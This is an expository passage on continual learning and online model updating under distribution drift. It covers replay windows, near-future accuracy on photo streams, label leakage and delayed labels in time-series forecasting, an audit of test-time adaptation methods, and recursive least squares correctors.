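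In the random-walk example, the 173-label window's regret against the moving optimum grows in proportion to T, but the frozen model's regret grows in proportion to T², so regret that never vanishes is not a reason to freeze a model.

### All past tasks or only the current one

Lanzillotta and colleagues compare two extreme policies on a stream of tasks, each a stretch of data with a constant distribution. Their joint learner draws each training batch from all the tasks so far, in proportion to their length. This amounts to replay (mixing stored older examples into updates) with unlimited storage. Their independent learner draws only from the current task and resets its parameters to fixed starting values whenever a new task begins. Both learners are given the task boundaries and use the same amount of computation per update. The score is the average loss on the current task over the whole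 stream, so remembering an old task improves the score only if it helps with the current one.

The comparison depends on instability and transient error. Instability is the joint learner's loss on the current task minus the independent learner's, once both have converged. It is positive if the joint learner's compromise between tasks fits the current task worse. Transient error is the average amount by which a learner's loss exceeds its own converged level during the task. The joint learner's advantage is then

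(independent learner's transient error − joint learner's transient error) − instability

In longer tasks, the error from initial learning is averaged over more steps, so the term in brackets shrinks while instability stays the same. If instability is positive, the independent learner does better once tasks exceed a critical duration. This duration is the difference between the two learners' total transient errors, divided by the instability. For example, if learning a task from scratch adds 60 units of excess loss in total, starting from the joint learner's parameters adds 10, and the instability is 0.1 per step, the joint learner does better on tasks shorter than 500 steps.

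For quadratic losses, Lanzillotta and colleagues split instability into a bias and a variance. The bias arises because the parameters that work best on average across all tasks are not the best ones for the current task. Gradients also differ between tasks, which adds noise to every update and produces the variance. A smaller step size or a larger batch reduces the variance but not the bias.

### Why the size of the drift cancels out

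In the paper's diffusive model, the optimum takes a random step between tasks and stays fixed during each task. After many tasks, the critical duration no longer depends on the size of the drift, so faster drift does not favour the independent learner. A one-parameter version with a loss of half the squared distance from the optimum shows why. Let q be the variance of the optimum's move between tasks, η the step size and N the number of updates per task.

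After k tasks, the optimum's expected squared distance from its origin is kq. The independent learner restarts from that origin on each task. Each update multiplies its squared distance from the optimum by (1 − η)², so its total excess loss over the task is about kq/(4η).

The joint learner converges on the average of all k optima. The expected squared distance from this average to the newest optimum is about kq/3, for the same reason that a window's lag contributes qw/3. This costs the joint learner kq/6 at every update, or Nkq/6 over the task. It starts each task close to its own converged value, so its transient error is negligible. The two totals are equal when

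N = 3/(2η)

Both terms are proportional to kq, so kq cancels. With η = 0.01, the break-even point is about 150 updates per task, however far the optimum moves. The general formula also depends on the curvature of the loss and on whether the drift affects the directions in which the inputs vary most, but not on the overall size of the drift.

The cancellation is exact only in the limit of many tasks. Early in the stream, part of the independent learner's starting error comes from the spread of its initial values, not from drift. In simulations of the 10th, 50th, 100th and 500th tasks, the range of conditions in which the joint learner did better shrank steadily towards the long-run boundary.

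The size of the drift still matters for a deployed model. The cancellation depends on the independent learner returning to the origin before each task, so that it has more to relearn as the joint learner's bias grows. A model that continues from its latest parameters starts each task roughly one move away from the optimum, however many tasks have passed. Its error stays bounded while the joint learner's keeps growing, so in a long enough random walk it beats the joint learner at any task duration. Lanzillotta and colleagues define this variant but leave benchmarking it to future work.

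The comparison also does not include a frozen model. In the one-parameter version, a model frozen at the origin has an expected squared distance of kq from the optimum, and the joint learner has about kq/3. Learning equally from all of the past therefore gives an error about two thirds lower than the frozen model's, but that error still grows without limit.

### What the benchmarks showed

Lanzillotta and colleagues tested the two learners on three task sequences. CLEAR contains photos of ten kinds of object, whose appearance changed gradually between 2004 and 2014. MD5 switches abruptly between five unrelated image datasets. MT10 is a set of ten simulated robot-arm tasks, such as closing a drawer.

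| Sequence | Updates per task | Independent learner | Joint learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR (accuracy) | 3,000 | 46.5% | 68.1% |
| MD5 (accuracy) | 3,000 | 47.0% | 43.0% |
| MT10 (success rate) | 500 | 51.4% | 27.4% |

Past data helped on CLEAR, where images of laptops from 2006 are still useful for recognising laptops from 2010, and hurt on the other two. When Lanzillotta and colleagues increased the time per CLEAR task to 12,000 updates, accuracy rose to 64.1% for the independent learner and 73.2% for the joint one, narrowing the gap from about 22 points to 9. Instability was indistinguishable from zero at that length, so the theory predicts that the gap will keep shrinking but the joint learner will stay ahead.

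They also made two controlled changes to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. In one version they scrambled the pixels in a central patch, and in the other they reassigned some of the labels. Reassigning labels created more instability because the same image then needed different answers in different tasks. In both versions, the joint learner's advantage declined roughly in proportion to 1/N, and greater instability lowered the whole curve, as the formula predicts.

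None of the three main sequences shows the joint learner's advantage turning into a disadvantage as tasks get longer. MD5 and MT10 were already past their critical durations at the shortest length tested, and CLEAR probably has no critical duration. The experiments therefore support the formula's two components better than they support its prediction of this reversal.

### A window over tasks

Lanzillotta and colleagues propose a learner that draws its batches from the W most recent tasks and never resets. The best W depends on how the optimum moves from task to task. If the optima are scattered around a fixed centre, the learner should use all tasks so far. If they move steadily in one direction, it should use only the current task. If they follow a random walk, the best W is finite.

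In the random walk, a longer window increases the bias in proportion to W. It also makes the learner's target more stable, because replacing one old task with a new one changes the average less, so the error from the target's movement is proportional to 1/W. In simulations with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 updates per task, the best windows were 173, 17, 2 and 1 tasks, respectively. With these settings, the windowed learner matched or beat both extremes at every task length.

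The first of these windows is as long as the 173-label window above, although its formula is different. With one update per task and unit curvature, its length is √3/η, which is 173 for a step size η of 0.01. The earlier formula, √(3σ²/q), is √3 divided by the ratio of drift to noise, which was also 0.01. That ratio is approximately the best step size for a random walk, so the two formulas agree when the step size is well chosen.

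The two models differ in why a longer window helps. In the one-number model, it averages out label noise. In the model of Lanzillotta and colleagues, the learner can draw fresh examples from every task, and the step size and batch size control the effect of label noise, so the best window depends on neither the amount of label noise nor the size of the drift. An operator with few labels per task has another reason to keep old data, which their formula leaves out.

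The method also requires knowing where tasks begin and what kind of drift to expect. Lanzillotta and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the drift itself would invalidate a fixed window, and they suggest adapting the window. They have tested the windowed learner only in simulations of quadratic losses.

### Photo streams and the blind classifier

Real streams can contain several kinds of change at once, and each kind needs a different window. Two photo collections, both presented in timestamp order, became the standard examples. CLOC contains 39 million Flickr photos, and the task is to identify which of 713 regions a photo comes from. CGLM contains about 460,000 Wikimedia Commons photos of 10,788 landmarks.

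In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested a blind classifier on these streams, which predicts the most common label among the last few without using the photo. On CLOC, it was right 17% of the time using the last ten labels. On CGLM, it was right 50% of the time by repeating the last label, whereas a random guess would be right about 0.01% of the time. The labels come in runs, probably because people upload several photos of the same place together. Labels also come in runs in the electricity-price dataset that Žliobaitė examined.

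Hammoud and colleagues built a method called OverAdapt to test whether neural networks exploit these runs. It keeps a pretrained network fixed except for the last layer, which it trains on only the newest photos. They scored it on the next photos in the stream and, at the end, on held-out photos from the whole period.

| Method | CGLM, next photos | CGLM, past photos | CLOC, next photos | CLOC, past photos |
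|---|---|---|---|---|
| OverAdapt: newest photos, last layer | 82% | 5% | 27% | 1% |
| Newest photos, whole network | 78% | 7% | 24% | 1% |
| Random stored photos, whole network | 34% | 42% | 14% | 18% |

The choice of training photos mattered far more than the choice of layers. Training on the newest photos gave high scores on the next photos but near-zero scores on past ones, while training on random stored photos gave similar scores on both. OverAdapt would look like an excellent way to keep up with changing data if it were judged only by predict-then-update evaluation.

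### Near-future accuracy

Hammoud and colleagues therefore proposed near-future accuracy. After learning from the photos up to time t, the model is tested on the photo S places after the next one. They chose the smallest S at which the blind classifier does no better than chance, so that the runs no longer help but the distribution has changed as little as possible. This gave S = 256 for CGLM and S = 16,384 for CLOC. CLOC averages roughly 12,000 photos a day, so its gap is about a day and a half.

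The ranking reversed on this measure. Methods that trained on the newest photos lost about 70 percentage points on CGLM, while those that trained on random stored photos scored about the same as before. Methods that trained on half new and half random photos did almost as well on CGLM as those that used only random photos, but they retained less about the past.

This happens because the streams change at two speeds. The mix of landmarks in the next few photos changes within hours, while the appearance of a given landmark hardly changes over years. A last layer trained only on the newest photos learns to favour the handful of landmarks in them and loses what it had learned about the other 10,000. By the time the near-future photo arrives, the run of photos of those few landmarks has ended, and classifying the new photo depends on what the layer has lost. In the window formula, the label frequencies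 have a large q and need a short window, while the relation between image and label has a small q and needs a long one, so a single window for all the parameters can't suit both.

The best method also depended on the amount of computation. With the equivalent of ten updates per batch on CGLM and five on CLOC, a network trained on randomly chosen stored photos did best, using a last layer that compares directions instead of magnitudes. Its near-future accuracy was 38% on CGLM and 16% on CLOC. With enough computation for only one update per batch, the best method on CGLM kept its network fixed. It stored the features that the network had extracted from past photos and gave each new photo the label of its nearest neighbours, reaching 29%.

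Weighting all past data equally is not the best choice either. Jain and Shenoy trained models on 18 million of the older CLOC photos and tested them, without further updates, on photos from the following five years. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 45.9% in the first year to 41.0% in the fifth. They then trained a second, small network to decide how quickly each photo should lose weight with age, based on its content. They trained this network on two million photos from the months just after the training period. With these weights, accuracy fell only from 49.1% to 47.2%.

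Access to newer photos explains part of this gain, but probably not most of it. Other reweighting methods that also used a recent validation set reached at most 43.3% in the fifth year. Reducing photos' weights with age at a fixed exponential rate worked better than weighting them equally, and making the decline depend on the photo worked better still. These models were frozen throughout the test, so the choice of past data also affects how well a frozen model keeps its accuracy over time. The absolute scores are hard to compare with other work on CLOC. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (Bornschein, Li and Rannen-Triki, 2024) cites accuracies of only 10 to 20% on held-out photos for conventional training.

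### Whether using recent labels requires new weights

Hammoud and colleagues call the correlation between neighbouring labels spurious. This seems too harsh for a service that learns each label before the next prediction. Runs of the same label are a real feature of the stream, and a model that uses them makes fewer mistakes. Near-future accuracy instead measures how well the model would do if every label arrived 256 or 16,384 photos late. The appropriate measure depends on when the service gets its labels.

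Even if it is fair to gain accuracy from the runs, a model may not need to change its parameters to do so. The blind classifier has no trained weights and uses only a short list of recent labels, which a frozen model could also receive as input.

The 2023 results are now mainly of historical interest, because later methods separate the two kinds of change. Bornschein and colleagues trained a transformer that receives the 512 most recent photos and their labels along with each new photo. They also updated its weights throughout the stream, using gradient steps on both new and replayed photos. The model predicted the next CLOC label correctly 18% of the time from recent labels alone, about as often as the blind classifier, 19% from the new photo alone, and 59% from the new photo and recent examples together. A stronger fixed network for extracting image features raised this to 70%. Earlier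 methods had reached at most about 38%, although the first CLOC experiments are not fully comparable because they filtered out some of the short-term correlation.

The combined score is far higher than the sum of the two separate scores. Recent labels alone suggest only a few likely places, and a photo alone often fits many places. With both, the network can probably compare the new photo with recent ones and copy the label of the closest match.

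In this design, replay also trains the weights on what all the tasks have in common, leaving temporary details to be inferred from the context. Bornschein and colleagues also built a stream of handwritten characters in which the meaning of the labels changed at random from task to task. Without replay, the network usually failed to learn to use the recent examples in its context. With replay, the same weights had to work for both the current task and earlier ones with conflicting labels, so the network could succeed only by inferring the current meanings from those examples. After about 30 tasks, it needed just a few examples of each new task to predict well.

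Bornschein and colleagues stopped the weight updates at six points in the CLOC stream, between 0.5 million and 20 million photos, to measure how much the updates still contributed. From then on, the network's weights were frozen, but its inputs still included recent labels. Updates mattered most early in the stream but continued to improve accuracy after more than 10 million photos.

This is evidence that recent inputs do not fully substitute for updating the weights, but it doesn't show that the updates were tracking drift. A network frozen at 10 million photos has trained on only about a quarter of the stream, so it may score worse only because it has seen fewer examples. Testing a network trained on as many photos as the updated one, but all from before the freeze, would distinguish the two explanations. The scores also assume that every label is available almost immediately. If labels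 arrived 16,384 photos late, none of the 512 examples in the context would belong to the current run, and most of the benefit of recent labels would probably disappear.

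## Forecasts whose outcomes arrive late

A forecast of the next 24 hours takes 24 hours to score in full. Until then, an updating model can learn only from older forecasts, and the optimal parameters may have changed in the meantime. A short delay makes updating less useful, and a long delay can make it worse than leaving the model frozen. Many published evaluations ignored the delay, which made updating look better than it is.

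### When a label becomes usable

Suppose a model forecasts the next 24 hourly values, and does so every hour. Its forecast from noon on Monday covers 1 p.m. that day to noon on Tuesday.

| Time | Known part of the noon forecast's label | Possible update |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 1 p.m. | 1 of 24 values | On the known part only |
| Monday, 6 p.m. | 6 of 24 values | On the known part only |
| Tuesday, noon | 24 of 24 values | On the whole label |
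| Wednesday, noon | 24 of 24 values | First update if meter data take a day to process |

By noon on Tuesday the model has issued 23 more forecasts, and none has a complete label yet. In general, if a forecast covers H steps, a model at time t can train only on forecasts made at time t − H or earlier (Zhao and Shen, 2024, *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*).

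Earlier research often broke this rule. *Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2022) introduced FSNet, a network that combines quick adaptation with a slower memory for recurring patterns. Evaluations that followed its set-up let a model train at 1 p.m. on all 24 values of the noon forecast's label, when only the first existed. The 1 p.m. forecast covers 2 p.m. on Monday to 1 p.m. on Tuesday, so the model had just trained on 23 of the 24 values it was about to predict. These evaluations predicted before each update, but the answers still leaked through the overlapping labels of earlier forecasts.

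*Learning with Calibration* (2025) reports that the developers of DSOF, a later method, pointed out the leak and redefined the task so that models predict only unobserved values. *Act Now* (2024) makes the same criticism and warns that online updates may make forecasts worse once the leak is removed.

Zhao and Shen measured the effect on five datasets with FSNet, OneNet (which combines two forecasters and adjusts their weights) and PatchTST, a transformer. Each model took one gradient step per time step, using either the newest complete label or the leaked label of the previous forecast. The error was 107% higher on average with the complete labels. OneNet was the best model with leaked labels but the worst on two of the datasets with complete labels.

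On ETTh2, a set of hourly records from an electricity transformer, OneNet's squared error for 24-step forecasts was 0.53 with the leak and 2.97 without it. *Unmix Drift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2027) reports an error of 3.16 for a frozen convolutional network in the same set-up. The leak therefore made OneNet's improvement over the frozen network look like 83% instead of 6%.

Zhao and Shen interpret the gap as evidence of drift between the newest complete label and the current forecast. Drift probably explains some of it, but much of it may come from training on the values being forecast. Better metering could not have provided those values sooner, because they had not yet occurred.

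### How much delay an exponential average can bear

The one-number model with an optimum that returns to its mean gives a limit on the delay. As before, the optimum has variance V, its values k steps apart have correlation ρᵏ, and σ² is the variance of the label noise. Let d be the number of steps from a prediction to the first prediction that can use its label. Until now d has been 1. With a longer delay and a = 1 − α, the exponential average is

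θ(t) = α[y(t − d) + a·y(t − d − 1) + a²·y(t − d − 2) + …]

The condition that follows is our own calculation. The delay changes only one of the four parts of the expected squared error, the one that comes from the correlation between the average and the current optimum. Every label is d − 1 steps older, so this part becomes −2αVρᵈ/(1 − aρ). Adding up the parts as before, updating beats the frozen mean if

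σ²(1 − aρ) < V(2(1 + a)ρᵈ − 1 − aρ)

For d = 1 this is the earlier condition. Both sides are linear in a, so if the inequality holds at any step size, it also holds at a = 0 or at a = 1. If it holds at a = 0, then 2ρᵈ exceeds 1 + σ²/V, and substituting this shows that it holds at a = 1 as well. It is therefore enough to check the limit of very small steps, where a approaches 1:

ρᵈ > (1 + ρ)/4 and V/σ² > (1 − ρ)/(4ρᵈ − 1 − ρ)

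With ρ = 0.9, the right side of the first inequality is 0.475. Since 0.9⁷ is 0.478 and 0.9⁸ is 0.430, an exponential average can help with a delay of 7 steps but not 8, however precise the labels are. When ρ is close to 1, the right side is close to 1/2, so the longest delay at which the average can help is about the time a departure from the mean takes to halve. For the average to help with a delay of 24 steps, ρ has to be above about 0.971.

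The benefit almost disappears before the limit is reached. The table gives the expected squared error for ρ = 0.9, V = 10 and σ² = 1, where the frozen mean has an error of 10. The last column gives the error of a rule that multiplies the newest label's distance from the mean by ρᵈV/(V + σ²).

| Delay d | Best exponential average | Newest label, pulled towards the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
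| 4 | 7.19 | 6.09 |
| 7 | 9.999 | 7.92 |
| 8 | never below 10 | 8.32 |
| 24 | never below 10 | 9.94 |

The best step size also falls, from 0.67 at d = 1 to about 0.5 at d = 4 and 0.01 at d = 7. The rule in the last column never does worse than the frozen mean, because it relies less on older labels.

*The Forecast After the Forecast* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of this. Let r be the frozen model's error and g a proposed correction. Adding a fraction δ of the correction lowers the expected squared error if E[rg] is positive and δ lies between 0 and 2E[rg]/E[g²]. In the one-number model, E[rg] is positive at any delay if ρ is positive, so adding a small enough fraction of the exponential average's correction lowers the expected squared error, even when adding the whole correction raises it.

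Delay matters much less if the optimum does not return to earlier values. When the optimum follows a random walk, a delay of d steps adds (d − 1)q to the tracking error. In the earlier example with q = 0.0001, a delay of 24 steps raises the steady error from 0.010 to 0.012, and updating overtakes freezing near step 120 instead of step 100.

### An audit with enforced delays

*Training on the Future* (Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini, 2026) tested four published methods of test-time adaptation under an explicit delay rule. All four leave the forecaster frozen and train a small module around it by gradient steps. TAFAS adjusts both the inputs and the outputs. PETSA does the same with fewer parameters and a different loss. COSA adjusts only the outputs, using a short record of recent context. DynaTTA adjusts the inputs and varies the strength of its updates with how much the incoming data appear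 to have shifted.

Besides ETTh2, the audit used ETTm1 (transformer records every 15 minutes), Weather, Electricity and Traffic. The five datasets have between 7 and 862 series each. Fentazi and colleagues trained the forecaster on the first 25% of each dataset, used the next 5% for validation and treated the last 70% as a stream of 12,000 to 49,000 steps. At every step, the forecaster received the last 96 values and predicted the next 24.

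Under the release rule, a method could use the label for the forecast made at step s only from step s + d onward, where d was 24, 48 or 96. The inputs were always up to date. For methods that also learn from the known part of an incomplete label, the rule shortened that part by d − 24 steps. Fentazi and colleagues added the rule to the methods' published code and used the PatchTST forecaster and training recipe included in that code.

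To test whether two methods differed, they calculated the difference between the methods' losses at every step. They resampled these differences 500 times, using two-day blocks because errors at neighbouring steps are correlated. They called a difference significant if the middle 95% of the resampled averages excluded zero. Correlations that last longer than two days would make these intervals too narrow.

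The table gives mean squared errors at the shortest possible delay, 24 steps, after scaling each series by its mean and standard deviation in the training period. ELF-mix and the RLS bank are simpler correctors included in the audit for reference.

| Method | ETTm1 | ETTh2 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 1.801 | 1.120 | 1.043 | 71.836 | 2.574 |
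| Repeat the value from a day earlier | 0.963 | 1.484 | 1.768 | 6.456 | 0.783 |
| Frozen model | 1.524 | 1.373 | 0.655 | 4.755 | 0.413 |
| TAFAS | 1.403 | 1.386 | 0.656 | 4.807 | 0.412 |
| COSA | 1.024 | 1.734 | 0.648 | 5.525 | 0.412 |
| PETSA | 1.502 | 1.441 | 0.787 | 6.622 | 0.460 |
| DynaTTA | 0.617 | 1.488 | 0.697 | 5.456 | not run |
| ELF-mix | 0.562 | 1.065 | 0.610 | not run | not run |
| RLS bank | 0.661 | 1.508 | 0.624 | 4.758 | 0.410 |

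### Large gains on one dataset

On ETTm1, all four published methods improved on the frozen model. DynaTTA reduced the error by 60%, COSA by 33% and TAFAS by 8%. PETSA's reduction of 1.5% was significant for only one of three trained forecasters.

The frozen model was a weak baseline, since repeating the value from a day earlier gave a much lower error. Of the four published methods, only DynaTTA beat that naive rule at the shortest delay. The best overall result, 0.515, came from a linear regression that Fentazi and colleagues fitted as the data arrived, without using the frozen model's forecasts. These gains show that recent data were useful on ETTm1, but they are weak evidence that updating improves a good forecaster.

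COSA's error on ETTm1 fell from 1.024 to 0.901 when the delay increased from 24 steps to 48. At 24 steps, it made 1,951 updates on incomplete labels, which apparently did more harm than good. At longer delays it made no such updates, because no part of the labels was known yet.

### Harm on ETTh2 and little change elsewhere

On ETTh2, none of the four methods was significantly better than the frozen model at any delay. The table shows how much each corrector added to the frozen model's error. Most values are averages over three trained forecasters, but those for PETSA and DynaTTA at 48 and 96 steps come from only one.

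| Method | d = 24 | d = 48 | d = 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAFAS | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| COSA | +0.36 | +0.50 | +0.76 |
| PETSA | +0.07 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| DynaTTA | +0.11 | +0.21 | +0.21 |
| RLS bank | +0.13 | +0.20 | +0.37 |
| ELF-mix | −0.31 | −0.22 | −0.04 |

At 24 steps, only PETSA was significantly worse than the frozen model for all three forecasters. At 96 steps, COSA and the RLS bank were significantly worse for all three, and TAFAS was significantly worse for one of the three. PETSA and DynaTTA were tested with only one forecaster at 96 steps, and both were significantly worse for it. ELF-mix was significantly better than the frozen model for two of the three forecasters at 24 steps and indistinguishable from it at 96. Even ELF-mix did not significantly beat a forecast that repeats the last value.

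How much harm COSA did depended on its settings. The figures above use the defaults in the released code. With the settings in its released scripts, which use fewer and smaller gradient steps, COSA's error on ETTh2 was within 0.0005 of the frozen model's at every delay. But on ETTm1 the same settings raised its error from 1.03 to 1.18 at the shortest delay. To choose the right settings, an operator would have to know in advance which kind of stream to expect.

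Outside ETTm1, the largest significant improvement by any published method was 0.5%, from TAFAS on Traffic at 24 steps. At longer delays on Traffic, TAFAS was significantly worse than the frozen model. On Electricity, all four methods were significantly worse than the frozen model at 24 steps, PETSA by 39%. The reference correctors did somewhat better. On Weather, the RLS bank reduced the error by about 7% and ELF-mix by 8 to 9% at the two longer delays. On Traffic, the RLS bank reduced it by 1.5 to 1.8%.

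The short training period should have favoured updating, because the frozen model never learned from the remaining 70% of the data, so the lack of gains on four of the five datasets is more telling. Liang and colleagues got similar results when they reran TAFAS without leaked labels. On eight datasets with iTransformer, a recent transformer forecaster, TAFAS had a higher error than the frozen model on six and the same error on two. With Autoformer, an older and less accurate forecaster, TAFAS had a slightly lower error on six of the eight.

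### Leaked labels and training recipes

Fentazi and colleagues also ran simple correctors with d = 1, which reproduces the leak. One corrector adds a running average of recent errors to each forecast. On ETTh2, with a PatchTST forecaster they had trained themselves, its error was 0.63 with leaked labels and 1.32 with proper ones, an increase of 110%. With the leak, it appeared to beat a forecast that repeats the last value, which had an error of 1.12. On ETTm1, removing the leak raised the error by only 6 to 8% for the RLS bank and a single RLS filter, but by 76% for a filter that discounts old data quickly.

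The forecaster's training recipe mattered even more. PatchTST trained with the published methods' recipe had a frozen error of 1.37 on ETTh2 and 4.76 on Electricity. With the same architecture and data, the auditors' recipe gave errors of 6.80 and 119.6. The auditors' recipe was better on ETTm1, with an error of 1.14 compared with 1.52.

On Electricity, the RLS bank reduced the badly trained model's error from 119.6 to 5.7, which was still higher than the well-trained model's error without correction. Correction can also change which forecaster is best. On ETTm1, frozen PatchTST had a lower error than a frozen linear forecaster (1.14 versus 1.53), but with the bank added to both, the linear forecaster had the lower error (0.56 versus 0.64).

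### Recursive least squares, line by line

The RLS bank has a separate recursive least squares filter, a standard tool in signal processing, for each series and each of the 24 steps ahead. Each filter's input x has four entries: the frozen forecast, the constant 1, the last observed value and the value from one day before the target time. The filter subtracts the past day's average from the two observed values. The corrected forecast is wᵀx, the sum of the entries weighted by w. The weights start at (1, 0, 0, 0), so the first corrected forecast equals the frozen one.

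When a label y arrives, the filter retrieves the x that it used for that forecast and makes three calculations:

1. g = Px / (λ + xᵀPx)
2. w ← w + g(y − wᵀx)
3. P ← (P − g xᵀP) / λ

The matrix P records how uncertain the filter is about each combination of weights. The first line turns this uncertainty into a gain, g, which is larger in directions where past data provide less information. The second line moves the weights by the gain times the forecast error. The third line reduces the uncertainty in the direction the new example gives information about, then divides the whole matrix by the forgetting factor λ.

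If λ is 1, all past examples count equally and the gain shrinks towards zero. If λ is below 1, each new example multiplies the weight of earlier ones by λ, so the estimate depends mainly on about the last 1/(1 − λ) examples. The division in the third line keeps the gain from vanishing, much as adding q does in the Kalman filter.

Suppose a filter's only input is the frozen forecast, and x = 50, y = 45, w = 1, λ = 1 and P = 0.0004. Then xᵀPx is 1 and g is 0.02/2 = 0.01. The error is −5, so w falls to 0.95, as it did after the gradient step in the first demand example. P also falls, to 0.0002, which reduces the filter's step size. If the same x and y occur again, g is 0.0067 and w moves only to 0.933.

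Forgetting can destabilize the filter when an input stays at zero for a long time. Over 1,000 such steps, the filter gets no information about the input's weight, but dividing by λ = 0.99 at each step multiplies the corresponding entry of P by about 23,000. The next non-zero value can then change the weight enormously. Fentazi and colleagues prevented this by limiting the average of P's diagonal entries to 10, which reduced a single filter's error on Electricity from about 53 million to 6.0.

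The matrix is essential for these inputs. A simpler filter with one step size for all four weights had errors between 8.7 and 103 on ETTh2 with proper labels, while the frozen linear forecaster it was correcting had an error of 1.29.

### Choosing, voting and mixing under delay

The best forgetting factor varies with the dataset and the delay, so the bank runs six filters, with λ from 0.99 to 1, and adds the unchanged frozen forecast as a seventh candidate.

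One way to combine the seven is with a selector that uses whichever has had the lowest loss so far, but this did badly. On the linear forecaster, the selector had an error of 2.75 on ETTh2 and 10.52 on Weather, compared with 1.29 and 1.41 for the frozen forecaster. Giving less weight to older losses hardly helped. Fentazi and colleagues attribute this to the delay. When a filter starts to fail, the selector keeps using it for up to d more steps because the evidence of failure has not arrived. If the filter's squared error jumps from 0.5 to 50, the 24 forecasts issued in that time add as much to the total as 2,400 forecasts made before the jump.

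The selector may also have ranked the filters on the wrong evidence. On ETTm1, its error matched that of the fastest-forgetting filter to four decimals at every delay, so it apparently never left that filter for long, even though slower filters had errors about 20% lower. A selector that ranked the filters by the errors of their issued forecasts would have moved to a slower one. The experiment may therefore overstate how much delay alone harms selection.

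The bank instead takes the median of the seven forecasts, separately for each series and step ahead. The median needs no labels, so their delay doesn't affect how the forecasts are combined. It also limits the effect of extreme forecasts. If the seven forecasts are 48, 49, 49.5, 50, 50.5, 51 and 3,000, the median is 50, while the mean is 471. This mattered on Electricity, where some filters had errors in the thousands and the bank's error was 6.0.

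The median fails when most of the candidates are slightly wrong in the same way. Six of the seven adapt, so their shared error can determine the median even when the frozen forecast is the best. This made the bank harmful on ETTh2.

ELF-mix avoids this problem by giving the frozen forecast a larger role. The method comes from earlier work on adapting large forecasting models, and Fentazi and colleagues reimplemented it with delayed labels. It fits a linear forecaster to the last 96 values by recursive least squares, with no forgetting, and averages its output with the frozen forecast, giving more weight to whichever has had the lower recent error. If the weights are proportional to the inverse errors and the linear forecaster's error is nine times the frozen model's, the frozen model gets 90% of the weight.

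ELF-mix's errors on ETTh2 suggest that it moves only part of the way toward the frozen model as labels get later, though Fentazi and colleagues describe it as converging to that model. At 96 steps the linear forecaster alone had an error of 1.44 and the frozen model 1.37, so the average weights were probably close to equal. The mixture's error was 1.33, lower than both, which can happen when two forecasters make different mistakes. Giving each forecaster only part of the weight also limits the damage from a mistake before late labels arrive. If one forecaster is wrong and the other is right, equal weights cut the squared error to a quarter of what the wrong forecaster would have had alone.

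ELF-mix uses delayed losses to set its weights, and it beat the median bank on both ETT datasets. This result weakens one of the conclusions of the audit by Fentazi and colleagues, that delay harms learned mixing weights in the same way as it harms selection.

The bank's main advantages are speed and scale. It takes 56 microseconds per step on a dataset with seven series. ELF-mix takes about 7 milliseconds, which made it impractical for Electricity and Traffic. DynaTTA takes about 2,500 times as long per update as the bank.

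### Methods designed for late labels

Several methods try to make up for the missing labels. DSOF, for example, trains a small student network on top of the main forecaster. The method updates slowly on complete labels, with replay, and quickly on estimates of the values that have not arrived yet.

Proceed, by Zhao and Shen, compares the current input, which is available without delay, with the newest example that has a complete label, and summarises the difference as a vector. A second network turns the vector into factors that rescale the forecaster's parameters for the current forecast. Zhao and Shen train this network on shuffled historical data to expose it to many kinds of change. They report an average error 21.9% lower than that of the forecasters without Proceed.

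Unmix Drift, the method of Li and colleagues, changes how the comparison works. It splits both examples into two learned components and compares the components before combining them. Li and colleagues tested it against the other methods on three forecasters, five datasets and three horizons, with the same delay rule for all. These are the squared errors for 24-step forecasts with PatchTST:

| Method | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
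|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 2.880 | 0.549 | 0.746 | 4.207 | 0.378 |
| Gradient steps on delayed labels | 2.092 | 0.455 | 0.735 | 4.143 | 0.376 |
| DSOF | 9.761 | 0.684 | 1.199 | 4.582 | 0.475 |
| Proceed | 1.977 | 0.429 | 0.729 | 3.935 | 0.339 |
| Unmix Drift | 1.858 | 0.423 | 0.727 | 3.917 | 0.334 |

Unmix Drift beat the frozen model in all 45 combinations, Proceed in 44, and plain gradient steps on delayed labels in 42. DSOF was worse than the frozen model in 25 of the 30 combinations that used a transformer.

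On ETTh2 with PatchTST, Unmix Drift's advantage over the frozen model fell from 35% for 24-step forecasts to 18% for 48-step and 2% for 96-step forecasts. The labels for longer forecasts arrive later, but longer forecasts are also harder, so unlike the audit, this comparison does not isolate the effect of delay.

These results favour updating much more than the audit's do, perhaps partly because of the amount of training data. As in Zhao and Shen's work, the initial training set was only 20% of each dataset. Plain gradient steps adjust every parameter of the forecaster, so applying them over the rest of the data gives it a lot more training, whereas the methods in the audit could change only a small module. Li and colleagues did not include a retrained model or a naive rule.

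In *Online Time Series Prediction Using Feature Adjustment*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) object that such splits imply nearly two years of deployment on the ETT datasets, during which an operator would very likely retrain. They trained on 60% of the data and streamed only the last 30%. Their method, ADAPT-Z, adds a correction to the forecaster's internal features just before its final layers. A small network computes the correction from the current features and the gradients of past forecasts whose labels are complete. As each label arrives, ADAPT-Z updates this network and the forecaster's last layer.

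ADAPT-Z reduced the error, averaged over three forecasters and three horizons, by 0.98% to 12.61% across 13 datasets. The reduction was below 5% on eight of them. These gains are smaller than Proceed's average, as expected given better-trained frozen models and a shorter stream.

Huang and colleagues also tested a version in which they trained the small network and fine-tuned the forecaster on the training data, then froze both before deployment. On PEMS04, a traffic dataset, the original model had an error of 0.1397, the frozen version 0.1196 and a version that kept updating 0.1192. On ETTm1, the errors were 0.2309, 0.2104 and 0.1948. Nearly all of the gain on PEMS04, and more than half of it on ETTm1, came without updating any parameters after deployment. The frozen network still received gradients from recent forecasts among its inputs, so it could respond to recent errors without changing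 its weights.

### What the audit did not test

Fentazi and colleagues did not run DSOF, Proceed, ADAPT-Z or Unmix Drift, so the 0.5% ceiling applies only to the four methods they tested. They used only one architecture, PatchTST, and only 24-step forecasts. The results for each of Weather, Electricity and Traffic come from a single trained forecaster, and the released code had no settings tuned to individual datasets.

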